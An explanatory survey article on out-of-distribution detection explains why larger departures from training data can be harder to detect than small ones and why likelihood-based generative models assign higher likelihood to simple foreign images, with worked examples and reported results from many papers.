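# When larger departures from training data are harder to detect than small ones

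## What does it mean for a large shift to be harder to detect than a small one?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine learning model's training data. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution, or foreign, and inputs from the same source are called in-distribution. Most models have no built-in way to reject an input, so a classifier trained only on food images will give a selfie a food label. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives that example and a more serious one, a self-driving car that meets an object absent from its training data and should hand control back to a person. The term "OOD detection" dates from 2017, and researchers now build such detectors for medical scans, control systems and the search for new materials, among other things.

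A detector sometimes misses a large departure from the training data but catches a smaller one. Most people expect the opposite, and they are usually right. If a model has learned from pictures of animals and plants, a photograph of a house number usually stands out more than a picture of an unfamiliar animal. Whether a given case is an exception depends on what "larger" means, and most of the difficulty is in defining that.

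### Scores, thresholds and grades

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines it as a rule that accepts an input when its score reaches the threshold and rejects it otherwise. Negating the score turns it into an anomaly score, and the detector then flags inputs that score above the threshold. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so researchers prefer metrics that do not depend on one arbitrary threshold.

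The most common measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a random foreign input scores as more anomalous than a random normal one, an interpretation also given in *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a widely used benchmark. Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and three foreign inputs score 3, 5 and 6. The foreign input has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means the detector tends to score normal inputs as more anomalous than foreign ones.

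FPR95 is the share of foreign inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of normal inputs pass. If 30 out of 200 foreign inputs get through at that threshold, FPR95 is 15%. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%. The letters stand for "false positive rate", which confuses many readers because "normal" counts as the positive answer. Some papers reverse the measure. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and counts the clean readings that set off the alarm. Its results also show that a detector can do well on AUROC and poorly on this measure. On a simulated lunar lander with a sticking engine control, one detector reached an AUROC of 0.919 but still raised a false alarm on about half of the clean readings.

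### Two kinds of difference

An input can differ from the training data because it looks different or because it shows a new kind of object. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, a 2024 analysis of methods and benchmarks, treats these as separate axes. A driving system that encounters a bicycle for the first time faces a semantic shift, because it has no category for bicycles. If the system was trained only on daytime images, it faces a covariate shift at night, because familiar kinds of objects look different. A covariate shift changes the distribution of the inputs x but not the probability of a label y given x. In a semantic shift, the new labels do not overlap the old ones.

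The line between semantic and covariate shift is less clear than the notation suggests. The *ImageNet-OOD* paper describes a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles that is then shown a cat. The cat belongs to a new class if the network learned "dog", but is an unusual-looking member of a familiar class if it learned "animal". *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) says the scope of semantic shift "remains poorly defined". There is also no fixed way to weigh one kind of shift against the other, so there is no general answer to whether a cat by day is further from the training data than a dog at midnight.

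### Four measures of size

Distance in the raw input is the most literal measure of a shift's size. *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (2026) rescales each dimension to run from 0 to 1 and takes the straight-line distance to the nearest training sample. It counts inputs at a distance of 0.15 or more as far. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark on medical records, creates shifts by multiplying one feature by 10, 100 or 1,000. Such distances are exact and quick to compute, but they can be nearly meaningless for images, because sliding a detailed photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values but nothing a viewer would care about.

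When most people call one picture further off than another, they mean that it differs more in meaning. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) uses a model trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in a hundred everyday classes. It treats CIFAR-10, which has ten other classes of animals and vehicles, as a near shift, and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, as a far one. The best earlier AUROCs were about 85% for the near shift and close to 99% for the far one; the paper raised the near figure to 96% with a large pre-trained network. *OpenOOD* defines near and far differently. Its near datasets differ from the training data only in meaning, while its far datasets also have an obvious change of style. It therefore classes pictures of clothing on a plain background as near for a model of handwritten digits,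 even though clothes and digits have little in common.

A third measure compares inputs by their activations in a neural network. Each layer turns an input into a list of activations, and distances between these lists often track resemblance better than distances between pixels do. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, sort foreign datasets into near, middle and far using the features of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. The house numbers are a middle shift from the CIFAR datasets but a far one from TinyImageNet, another set of everyday images, so whether a dataset counts as far depends on which dataset it is compared with. It also depends on how distance is measured, since three versions of CLIP largely agreed on the order when the distances used images, but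 not when they used text.

Finally, one can fit a probability model to the training data and treat inputs with lower probability under the model as further away. This has the advantage of accounting for the shape of the data.

Some researchers instead measure how much a shift increases a model's error. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), a benchmark on predicting the properties of materials, compares a model's error on materials meant to differ from its training data with its error on materials similar to that data. In 111 of the 264 test settings, the model did no worse on the materials meant to differ. This comparison can only be made once the correct answers are known.

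### The usual assumption, and its exact opposite

This literature generally assumes that out-of-distribution data become easier to detect as they depart further from the training data. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in order to challenge it in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. Results that fit the assumption are easy to find. In one of the lunar-lander tests by Mittag and colleagues, a fault multiplies every change in the craft's state by a constant factor. As that factor increases from 1.15 to 2.2, one detector's AUROC rises steadily from 0.608 to 0.927.

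Loose use of the word "near" can make the assumption that larger shifts are easier to detect true by definition. Anthony and colleagues point out that "near" typically refers to the difficult detection tasks. If "near" simply means hard to detect, no experiment could find that far shifts are harder.

So the definition has to fix distance separately from difficulty. Take one detector with score s and threshold τ, one measure of distance d, and one population of foreign inputs. The detection rate at distance r is

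D(r) = P( s(x) > τ, given that d(x) = r ).

A reversal is any pair of distances r₁ < r₂ for which D(r₁) > D(r₂), contrary to the usual assumption that D never falls as r grows. A dip in the middle of the curve is enough. The detector need not be worse than chance; for example, a fall from 90% caught to 70% caught is a reversal. The extreme case is an AUROC below 50%, which implies that at some threshold the detector flags normal inputs more often than foreign ones, so D is higher for no shift than for a real one.

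Statisticians have known for decades that a test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, can fall as the effect grows. They call this nonmonotonic power. The Wald test, a standard check on whether a coefficient differs from zero, compares an estimate with its standard error. Sometimes the standard error grows faster than the estimate, so the test statistic shrinks as the effect grows, and a very large effect can look like no effect. *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (2020) describes this problem. For models of yes-or-no outcomes, Savin and Würtz (1996) proved in *Power of Tests in Binary Response Models* that power goes to zero as the coefficients grow, in cases that often occur in practice. *Tests for changing mean with monotonic power* traces a similar fault in several popular tests to other quantities the tests rely on, which they estimate wrongly once the mean has changed.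 In these examples the size of an effect is not in dispute, because a coefficient is a number, but with images or text people can disagree about how to measure the size of a shift in the first place.

### A worked example on two axes

The Mahalanobis distance, which many detectors use, measures how far a point lies from the mean of the training data after dividing each direction by the spread of the data along it. For a point x, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ (the table of variances and covariances), its square is

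d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

When the axes are uncorrelated, this is just the squared move along each axis divided by the variance there, added up.

Suppose the training data have variance 100 along a wide axis and variance 1 along a narrow one, and squared distance from the mean is scaled by the variance along each axis. A move of 10 from the mean along the wide axis has a squared distance of 100/100 = 1. A move of 3 along the narrow axis has a squared distance of 9/1 = 9. If the data follow a bell curve in both directions, 95% of them have a squared distance below 5.99, so 5.99 is a natural cut-off.

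| Move from the mean | Straight-line distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Flagged at 5.99? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 along the narrow axis | 2 | 4 | No |
| 3 along the narrow axis | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| 10 along the wide axis | 10 | 1 | No |
| 25 along the wide axis | 25 | 6.25 | Yes |

The detector flags the move of 3 in the second row but passes the move of 10 in the third, even though the third is larger in straight-line distance. This reversal disappears in Mahalanobis distance, because the detector flags exactly the moves that are larger on that measure. It is also hard to call passing the third row a mistake, since 10 units is one standard deviation on the wide axis and a good part of the training data lies further out.

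Along any single direction, a longer move always raises the score. If foreign inputs were spread evenly in all directions at every distance, D(r) would never fall as r increased. The reversal occurs only if the population's large shifts run along the wide axis and its small ones along the narrow axis. The definition therefore has to specify both the population of inputs and the measure of distance.

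### Why a reversal needs a named measure

A larger shift can be harder to detect than a smaller one only if size is measured by something other than the detector's own score, because the detector flags every input that scores above its threshold and none that score below. But whenever a detector catches one input and misses another, someone can find a measure that places the missed input further from the training data. The claim that a detector missed the larger shift is therefore only as strong as the reasons for choosing the measure, and it is stronger if the measure was chosen before the result was known.

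Anthony and colleagues give a real example of the two-axis case. They trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, then tested detectors on images with ink marks. A detector that uses Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink, which does not. They explain that, as with the wide axis, differences in ink colour tend to lie along directions in which the network's activations already vary a lot (the rank correlation was a moderate 0.47), and Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences along those directions. This time the misses matter, because the classifier's accuracy fell by 9 points on images with black ink and by 20 on those with purple.

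Even so, that finding measures distance in colour from the lesion, which isn't necessarily the same as distance from the training images as a whole. In tests with colour charts instead of ink, the same team left out charts that covered a tenth of the picture or more, because detectors caught those well in every colour. A larger departure was therefore easier to detect when measured by area but harder when measured by colour.

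The main families of detector differ in how they measure an input's departure from the training data. Confidence detectors flag an input when a classifier gives no class a high probability. Feature-distance detectors flag activations that lie far from those of the training data, measured by the Mahalanobis formula or by the distance to the nearest training examples. Reconstruction detectors compress an input, rebuild it and flag a large error. Trained monitors learn from labelled examples of both normal and foreign inputs, which helps a great deal when such examples exist. With a single image from each foreign class, Fort and colleagues raised their score from 96% to 98.7%. In the materials benchmark of Yu and colleagues, fifteen detectors given no foreign examples averaged close to chance, while small classifiers trained on labelled ones separated normal from foreign inputs almost perfectly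 in a few settings. Likelihood detectors fit a generative model to the training data and flag inputs to which the model assigns a low likelihood. This comes closest to the everyday sense of "strange", but it fails when the model assigns foreign data a higher likelihood than the training data.

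## Why do generative models find foreign data more likely than their own training data?

A generative model learns from examples to produce new ones like them, and many can also compute the likelihood of any input. Researchers usually trace the idea of flagging low-likelihood inputs to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which studied how the reliability of a network's outputs depends on the novelty of its inputs. Its application was oil flow in pipelines.

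A probability density has to add up to one over all possible inputs, so training that raises it on the training data must lower it somewhere else, and foreign data seems the obvious place. For years nobody could fit a good enough density model to images to test this. By 2018 several kinds of network could, and two groups independently found that, on some very common test datasets, the models assign higher density to foreign data than to their own training data.

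### The experiments of 2018

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested three kinds of model. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities together. A variational autoencoder (VAE) squeezes an image into a short code and rebuilds it, which gives an approximate likelihood. Glow is a normalizing flow, a reversible function f that turns an image x into a code of the same size. Training pushes the codes of training images to resemble draws from a standard normal distribution. Because f is reversible, the likelihood is exact:

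log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|.

The first term is the log-density of the code. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x.

The paper gives likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.389 on the house numbers of SVHN. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and the model's density is typically about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher for a house number than for a new CIFAR-10 image. A Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on new clothes and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

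The PixelCNN and the VAE ranked both pairs in the same wrong order. Glow also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than its own data after training on CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) or ImageNet (a large set of everyday photographs). Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.

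Two further results limit the possible causes. The CIFAR-10 model gave a plain grey image 0.589 bits per dimension, far below anything else, but it gave random noise 15.773, so it does assign low likelihood to some very strange inputs. The effect also runs in only one direction. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, and one trained on digits gives clothes a lower likelihood than digits.

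*WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) found the same thing when it tested likelihood as a way to detect foreign data. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on house numbers was 7.5%, so the ranking was almost perfectly backwards. The same model reached 93.8% on shrunken ImageNet photographs, which are much closer in meaning to CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. The larger departure in meaning was therefore harder to detect. A VAE trained on clothes scored 42.3% on digits, while one trained on digits scored 100% on clothes.

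### High density with little probability

One explanation starts from the fact that, in spaces with many dimensions, the place where density is highest may contain almost none of the data. Take a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions. Its log-density at distance r from the centre is a constant minus r²/2. The squared distance of a random sample from the centre is a sum of 1,000 squared standard normal values, so it averages 1,000, and nearly all samples lie in a thin shell, called the typical set, within about 2 units of radius √1,000 ≈ 31.6. The log-density is 1,000/2 = 500 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher at the centre than on the shell, but there is so little volume near the centre that samples practically never fall there.

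Halving every coordinate of a sample moves it 15.8 units, reduces its squared radius from 1,000 to 250, and raises its log-density by 750/2 = 375 nats. Multiplying a sample by a factor c between 0 and 1 moves it 31.6(1 − c) units and raises its log-density by 500(1 − c²) nats, so larger departures along this path have higher likelihood. A likelihood detector that accepts 95% of normal samples has its threshold about 37 nats below the average. Shrinking a sample by a tenth raises its log-density by 95 nats, and the detector flags essentially none of these samples. Enlarging a sample by a tenth lowers its log-density by 105 nats, and the detector flags nearly all of them.

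Whether shrinking counts as a large shift depends on the measure, though. Two independent samples lie about 44.7 units apart, while the centre is only 31.6 units from each. For a detector that measures distance to the nearest training example, the centre would therefore be closer to the training data than a fresh normal sample is.

A small change to the example removes this objection. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, notes that the fault can arise when foreign data lie closer to the peak along low-variance directions that dominate the likelihood. Suppose the model's density is exactly right, and that 100 of the 1,000 directions have variance 1 while the other 900 have variance 0.01. Each direction lowers a training sample's log-likelihood by half a nat on average, whatever its variance, so the average sample is 500 nats below the peak. Now suppose the foreign data stay at the mean in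 the 900 low-variance directions and have five times the training variance in the other 100. They are only 250 nats below the peak on average, and so 250 nats more likely than the training data. Yet they lie about 22 units from the mean, against 10 for the training data, and about 25 units from a given training example, against 15 for a new sample from the training distribution.

Real models show this effect only partly in the form that the shell suggests. The codes of a CIFAR-10 Glow ought to lie near radius √3,072, or 55.4, but Choi and colleagues found CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA on shells with average radii between 42 and 54, so even the training data lay off the expected shell. Scoring images by their distance from that shell gave an AUROC of 74.4% on SVHN but 22.9% on CelebA and 12.3% on ImageNet. They concluded that it was too early to call typicality the sole reason for the failure.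 Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's likelihood into its two terms and found that the codes of SVHN images scored slightly lower than those of CIFAR-10, as a detector would need, but the volume term more than made up the difference.

### Less variance around the same mean

Nalisnick and colleagues offered an explanation in terms of variance. Let p* be the training distribution and q the foreign one, and suppose that both have the same mean x₀. Expanding the log-likelihood to second order around that mean gives

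E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{ H (Σ_q − Σ_p*) },

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀, the Σs are the two covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Around a peak the log-density curves downwards, so a foreign distribution with less variance gets a higher average likelihood. In the 1,000-dimensional example, H is minus the identity matrix and halving the samples cuts each variance from 1 to ¼. The formula then gives the same 375 nats.

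For a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, the formula reduces the likelihood difference between two datasets to a weighted sum of their variance differences in the three colour channels, and no weight can be negative. Summed over all pixel positions, the variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. SVHN's variance is lower in every channel, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for its house numbers whatever weights the model learns, and this version of Glow did assign them a higher likelihood. The formula explains why the effect runs only one way and why averaging several models doesn't remove it. It also predicts that pulling all pixel values towards middle grey should raise the likelihood of any dataset, which happened for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

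The paper calls the approximation crude. It assumes equal means, and the step to channel variances treats the pixels as uncorrelated, although pixels in photographs are strongly correlated.

### Distance or simplicity?

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) proposed that likelihood mostly tracks how simple an image is. Complexity was estimated from the image's file size after ordinary lossless compression, such as PNG. Across twelve datasets, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was −0.90 or stronger for models trained on CIFAR-10 and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST.

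Two of their datasets also happen to separate simplicity from variance. Noise images have a random value at every pixel, while each Constant image is filled with one random colour. A single pixel has the same mean and variance in both datasets, and that variance, about 85 on the scale used above, is larger than CIFAR-10's. A PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN) trained on CIFAR-10 gave Constant an average log-likelihood of −0.25 bits per dimension, compared with −2.21 for new CIFAR-10 images and −8.22 for Noise. If pixel variance determined likelihood, both Constant and Noise should have received low likelihoods.

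This counts against the channel-by-channel version of the variance formula but not against the full version, because the full version includes correlations between pixels. Constant images have no fine detail and vary only in overall colour, which is also a broad direction for photographs, so they closely resemble the foreign data in the example with 900 fine directions.

Another experiment by Serrà and colleagues is consistent with both the complexity and variance explanations. They averaged noise over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose at each step. They attributed the rise to complexity because only the block size had changed. But averaging over blocks of k by k pixels also divides the variance by k², so the variance explanation predicts the same rise.

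Their results for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 let us compare the model's likelihood with file size alone, counting larger files as more anomalous.

| Foreign data | AUROC from likelihood | AUROC from PNG file size |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 54.8% |
| CelebA (faces) | 62.1% | 41.4% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 35.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 48.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8.3% | 7.7% |
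| Constant | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The detector scores 58% on CIFAR-100, the standard near shift for this training set, and 8% on SVHN, the standard far one. Across the whole table, however, likelihood doesn't consistently rise with distance from the training data. Noise and Constant are both about as unlike a photograph as an image can be, yet the detector catches all of Noise and almost none of Constant. The datasets it misses are all simple. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) likewise reports that the effect is strongest when the training data are more complex than the foreign data.

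The model's likelihood depends on more than how simple an image is. Traffic signs usually compress to smaller files than CIFAR-10 images, so file size ranks them backwards, at 36%, but the likelihood ranks them the right way round, at 61%. The same goes for faces. The likelihood therefore contains some information about whether an image is familiar, but for digits and house numbers the advantage of being simple is much larger.

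### Splitting likelihood into two parts

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, put this trade-off into a formula. For foreign data from a distribution Q, the average log-likelihood under a model P_θ is

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q‖P_θ) − H[Q].

H[Q] is the entropy of the foreign data, the average cost of encoding them with a perfect model of Q. KL(Q‖P_θ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra cost of using the wrong model. Only this second quantity is about foreignness. The foreign data get the higher average likelihood whenever

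KL(Q‖P_θ) + H[Q] < KL(P‖P_θ) + H[P],

where P is the training distribution. That can happen even with a perfect model of P, as long as the foreign data have low enough entropy. The result also carries over from averages to single images when the gap is large. If the average gap in log-likelihood is μ and the two variances add up to σ², a random foreign image beats a random normal one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ².

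Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms, because entropy is hard to estimate in many dimensions. But the bits-per-dimension figures from 2018 give a rough idea of them, since Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a Glow on each of the two simpler datasets. A Glow trained on SVHN uses 2.057 bits per dimension for new SVHN images, 1.407 fewer than the CIFAR-10 model uses for new CIFAR-10 images. This difference is roughly the reduction due to SVHN's simplicity. The CIFAR-10 model uses 2.389 bits per dimension for SVHN images, so using the wrong model adds 0.332.

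| Foreign data and model | Saving from simpler data | Cost of the wrong model | Net advantage of the foreign data |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, model of CIFAR-10 | 1.407 | 0.332 | 1.075 |
| Digits, model of clothes | 1.696 | 0.571 | 1.125 |

In both pairs, using the wrong model adds bits, about 1,000 per image for the house numbers, but the simplicity of the foreign data reduces the total by several times as much. The true values of both the increase and the reduction are somewhat higher than the table shows, by the same amount, because the models trained on SVHN and MNIST aren't perfect either. When the pairing is reversed, the foreign data are more complex, so the mismatch and the complexity both add bits, which explains why the effect runs only one way.

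*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) perturbs an input more strongly the less it resembles a stored bank of normal examples. This raises the entropy of foreign inputs and puts the likelihoods back in the expected order. The correction works even when the flow receives only meaningless noise instead of the image. That fits the entropy explanation well, but here all the information about what is foreign must come from the stored examples rather than the flow.

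### Why the wrong model costs so little

Entropy explains why simple images can be encoded in few bits, but not why a network trained only on animals and vehicles encodes house numbers in nearly as few bits as a network trained on house numbers. If the CIFAR-10 model had needed another 1.1 bits per dimension to encode the house numbers, nobody would have noticed a problem.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the reason inside the flows. Each layer of such a flow keeps part of the pixel values fixed and uses them to compute a shift t and a scale s for the rest:

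y = (x + t) · exp(s).

The log-likelihood includes the sum of the scales, so training favors large ones. But a large scale also makes the code larger, which lowers its density, unless x + t is close to zero. Large scales therefore raise the likelihood only where −t closely predicts the pixel the network is about to change. This means an image gets a high likelihood when the network can predict its hidden pixels from its visible ones.

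Standard flows hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels in almost any picture have similar colours. A rule such as "a pixel surrounded by black is black" works for pictures of clothes and even better for white digits on a black background. Flows trained separately on CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN all gave the highest likelihood to SVHN.

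They then changed the flow's design to see whether the ranking would change. Hiding the whole top or bottom half of the image removes the neighbouring pixels, but an early layer encoded information about one half in the other, and a later layer used it. This also worked on digits, which the network had never seen. Clothes got a higher average likelihood than digits with either a different hiding pattern that prevented this or a bottleneck that forced the network's internal calculation through 50 or fewer numbers. As the bottleneck narrowed, the likelihood of the digits fell while that of the clothes stayed the same. For faces and house numbers, both changes narrowed the gap, but house numbers still had a slightly higher likelihood.

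This experiment distinguishes the explanations better than any other here. The ranking flipped although the datasets, and therefore their variances, file sizes and entropies, stayed the same, so simplicity alone can't explain it. Using the wrong model adds little code length because its pixel rules transfer from one kind of image to another, and a design that weakens those rules increases that extra length. In the terms of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, the bottleneck increased KL(Q‖P_θ) and left the entropy unchanged. The two explanations are compatible, and neither is sufficient alone.

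Kirichenko and colleagues also showed that the flows could separate two datasets when trained to raise the likelihood of one and lower that of the other. Ordinary training does not include the second objective. They proved that for any bounded density there is another that matches it on every training example and is arbitrarily high on any finite set of foreign images. Both densities get the same training score, so which one training finds depends on the design of the network.

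### Backgrounds and priors

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) divides an input into a background and a meaningful part. If the two are independent, the input's likelihood is the product of the two parts' likelihoods, and a large background can dominate the result. For images, this explanation is close to the simplicity one, because backgrounds tend to be flat areas of one colour, where a flow predicts pixels best.

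Their main evidence comes from DNA, which has no flat areas. They trained a network on sequences from known bacteria and used its likelihood to pick out bacteria discovered later, with an AUROC of 62.6%. The likelihood depended heavily on a sequence's GC-content, the share of its letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. A foreign sequence could therefore get a high likelihood from its overall composition without containing any of the patterns that mark the known groups. The detector was weak, though it still rated foreign sequences as less likely than known ones more often than not. The result suggests that generic statistics can outweigh specific ones in data other than images.

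Another possible cause is the prior, the simple distribution that the codes are supposed to follow. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argue that real data often fall into separate clusters, while the usual prior is a single bell-shaped lump. A smooth reversible function can't split one lump into two, so a region of high density must remain between the clusters, and foreign inputs can land there. They trained a flow on two clusters in two dimensions and tested it on points between them. With the usual prior, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the training clusters and −4.87 for the points in between. With a two-peaked prior, the average for the points in between fell to −40.11.

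In the image experiments, they trained models on only two kinds of clothing, trousers and sneakers. Switching to a two-peaked prior raised the negative log-likelihood of digits from 1,372 to 2,680 for Glow, and from 1,648 to 2,822 for a VAE. The choice of prior clearly matters, but it can't be the only cause, because the effect remained when they trained models with the ordinary prior on trousers alone or sneakers alone, where there is no second cluster to bridge. The method also needs someone to sort the training data into clusters beforehand, which is manageable for two kinds of clothing but much harder for all of CIFAR-10.

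### Why the models don't generate house numbers

A CIFAR-10 model can give house numbers a high density without generating them, because probability is density multiplied by volume. Suppose that in 1,000 dimensions each kind of image fills a region of width 1 in some directions and width 0.01 in the others. Complex images have 100 wide directions and simple ones have 50, so the regions have volumes of 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁰ and 10⁻¹⁹⁰⁰. If the model gives the simple region only 10⁻⁵⁰ of its total probability, its density there is still 10⁵⁰ times higher than in the complex region, but in practice it will never generate a simple image.

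Kamkari and colleagues (2024) give this geometric explanation of the effect. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the idea to explain why flows miss simple foreign inputs. The proposed remedy is to estimate the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data can vary around a point, and use it alongside the likelihood. High density with a low dimension would then suggest that an input is foreign. This fits the simplicity and entropy explanations, since simple images have fewer ways to vary.

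The typical-set explanation assumes that the training distribution can produce foreign images, but very rarely. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) disputes this. The source of CIFAR-10 images never produces a house number, so a model that matched it exactly would give house numbers a density of zero. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept the point and conclude that poor fit is probably part of the problem. The geometric explanation partly answers the objection because it can allow for poor fit, since the thin region of high density may belong to the model rather than the data.

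### Where the effect disappears

Better models don't reliably make better detectors, which suggests that poor fit isn't the main cause. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that the Diffusion Transformer, a much more modern image generator, can also fail badly at detection. The same paper fits a bell curve to each class of training data, as the Mahalanobis method does. Detection improved at every step as the paper deliberately worsened this fit by gradually replacing the estimated covariances with a generic one.

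Its one-dimensional example has normal data centred on 0 and foreign data centred on 2, both with variance 1. A model centred correctly on 0 has the highest likelihood on the normal data and detects the foreign data with an AUROC of about 86%. A model centred far to the left fits the normal data terribly but raises the AUROC to about 92%, because its likelihood falls steadily from left to right, so normal values on the left no longer score as unlikely as foreign ones.

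Changing the model's input helps more. Kirichenko and colleagues ran images through a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained their flows on its features instead of on pixels. Flows trained on the features of faces or house numbers reached AUROCs close to 100%. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 features reached a mediocre 73% on house numbers, but it did usually rate them less likely than CIFAR-10 images. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, applied a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that learns to remove noise, to the features of pre-trained networks. Its likelihoods detect foreign images about as well as the best other methods. They conclude that properties of image space cause the problem and that likelihood itself is sound.

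The effect also seems to be rare in tabular data. A VAE that Choi and colleagues trained only on ordinary credit card transactions detected fraudulent ones with an AUROC of 94.6%, and the flows of Kirichenko and colleagues assigned higher likelihood to their training data than to foreign data on every table tested. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines this rarity. Part of the reason may be that the columns of a table are usually meaningful quantities already, and that one column seldom predicts the next as well as one pixel predicts its neighbour.

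## Can likelihood be corrected, and does the same fault appear in text?

Likelihood depends on how simple an input is as well as how familiar it is, so most corrections try to remove the effect of simplicity. Nearly all of them improve detection in the case that made the problem famous, where a model trained on photographs has to detect images of house numbers. Some of them fail badly when the two datasets are swapped.

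### Flagging inputs that are too likely

The usual detector flags only inputs with low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, flag unusually high likelihood as well. They take a batch of M inputs and compute

ε = | (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |,

where H is the model's entropy, estimated by averaging −log p over the training images. To set the threshold, they draw 50 batches from held-out normal images, compute ε for each, and take the 99th percentile. The test assumes that foreign data have a different average likelihood from the training data, in either direction.

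With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while raising false alarms on 1% of normal batches. With a Glow trained on clothes, it flagged 14% of pairs of digits and every batch of ten. Batches help because chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the batch size, M. The method is much weaker on single images. When Kim reran it on a CIFAR-10 Glow, the AUROC for house numbers was 49%, about the same as guessing.

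Larger batches don't help when the foreign data have the same average likelihood as the normal data. A PixelCNN trained on clothes assigns almost exactly the same spread of likelihoods to NotMNIST, a set of letters in unusual typefaces, as to clothes, and the test flagged only 1% of letter batches even with 25 letters in each. But with a VAE trained on the same clothes, it flagged 99% of pairs of letters. The test did even worse with a Glow trained on faces, because the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images were closer to the training average than those of new faces. Any threshold that rejected the foreign images would also have rejected the normal ones.

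Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare many likelihoods instead of one. Their model, a probabilistic circuit, builds a joint probability from small distributions over groups of variables, so it also gives a likelihood for each group. On five tabular datasets, with thresholds meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, their test detected 98.7% of batches of 100 out-of-distribution inputs, compared with 60.8% for the typicality test. On single inputs it detected 4.0%, which is about its false-alarm rate.

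Very large batches cause a different problem. With full-size images of digits and batches of 1,000, the same test wrongly flagged 82.3% of *normal* batches. Its threshold comes from the circuit alone, and no circuit matches real digits exactly, so a large enough batch makes the mismatch detectable. Nalisnick and colleagues largely avoid this by setting their threshold on real held-out images.

### Comparing with a second score

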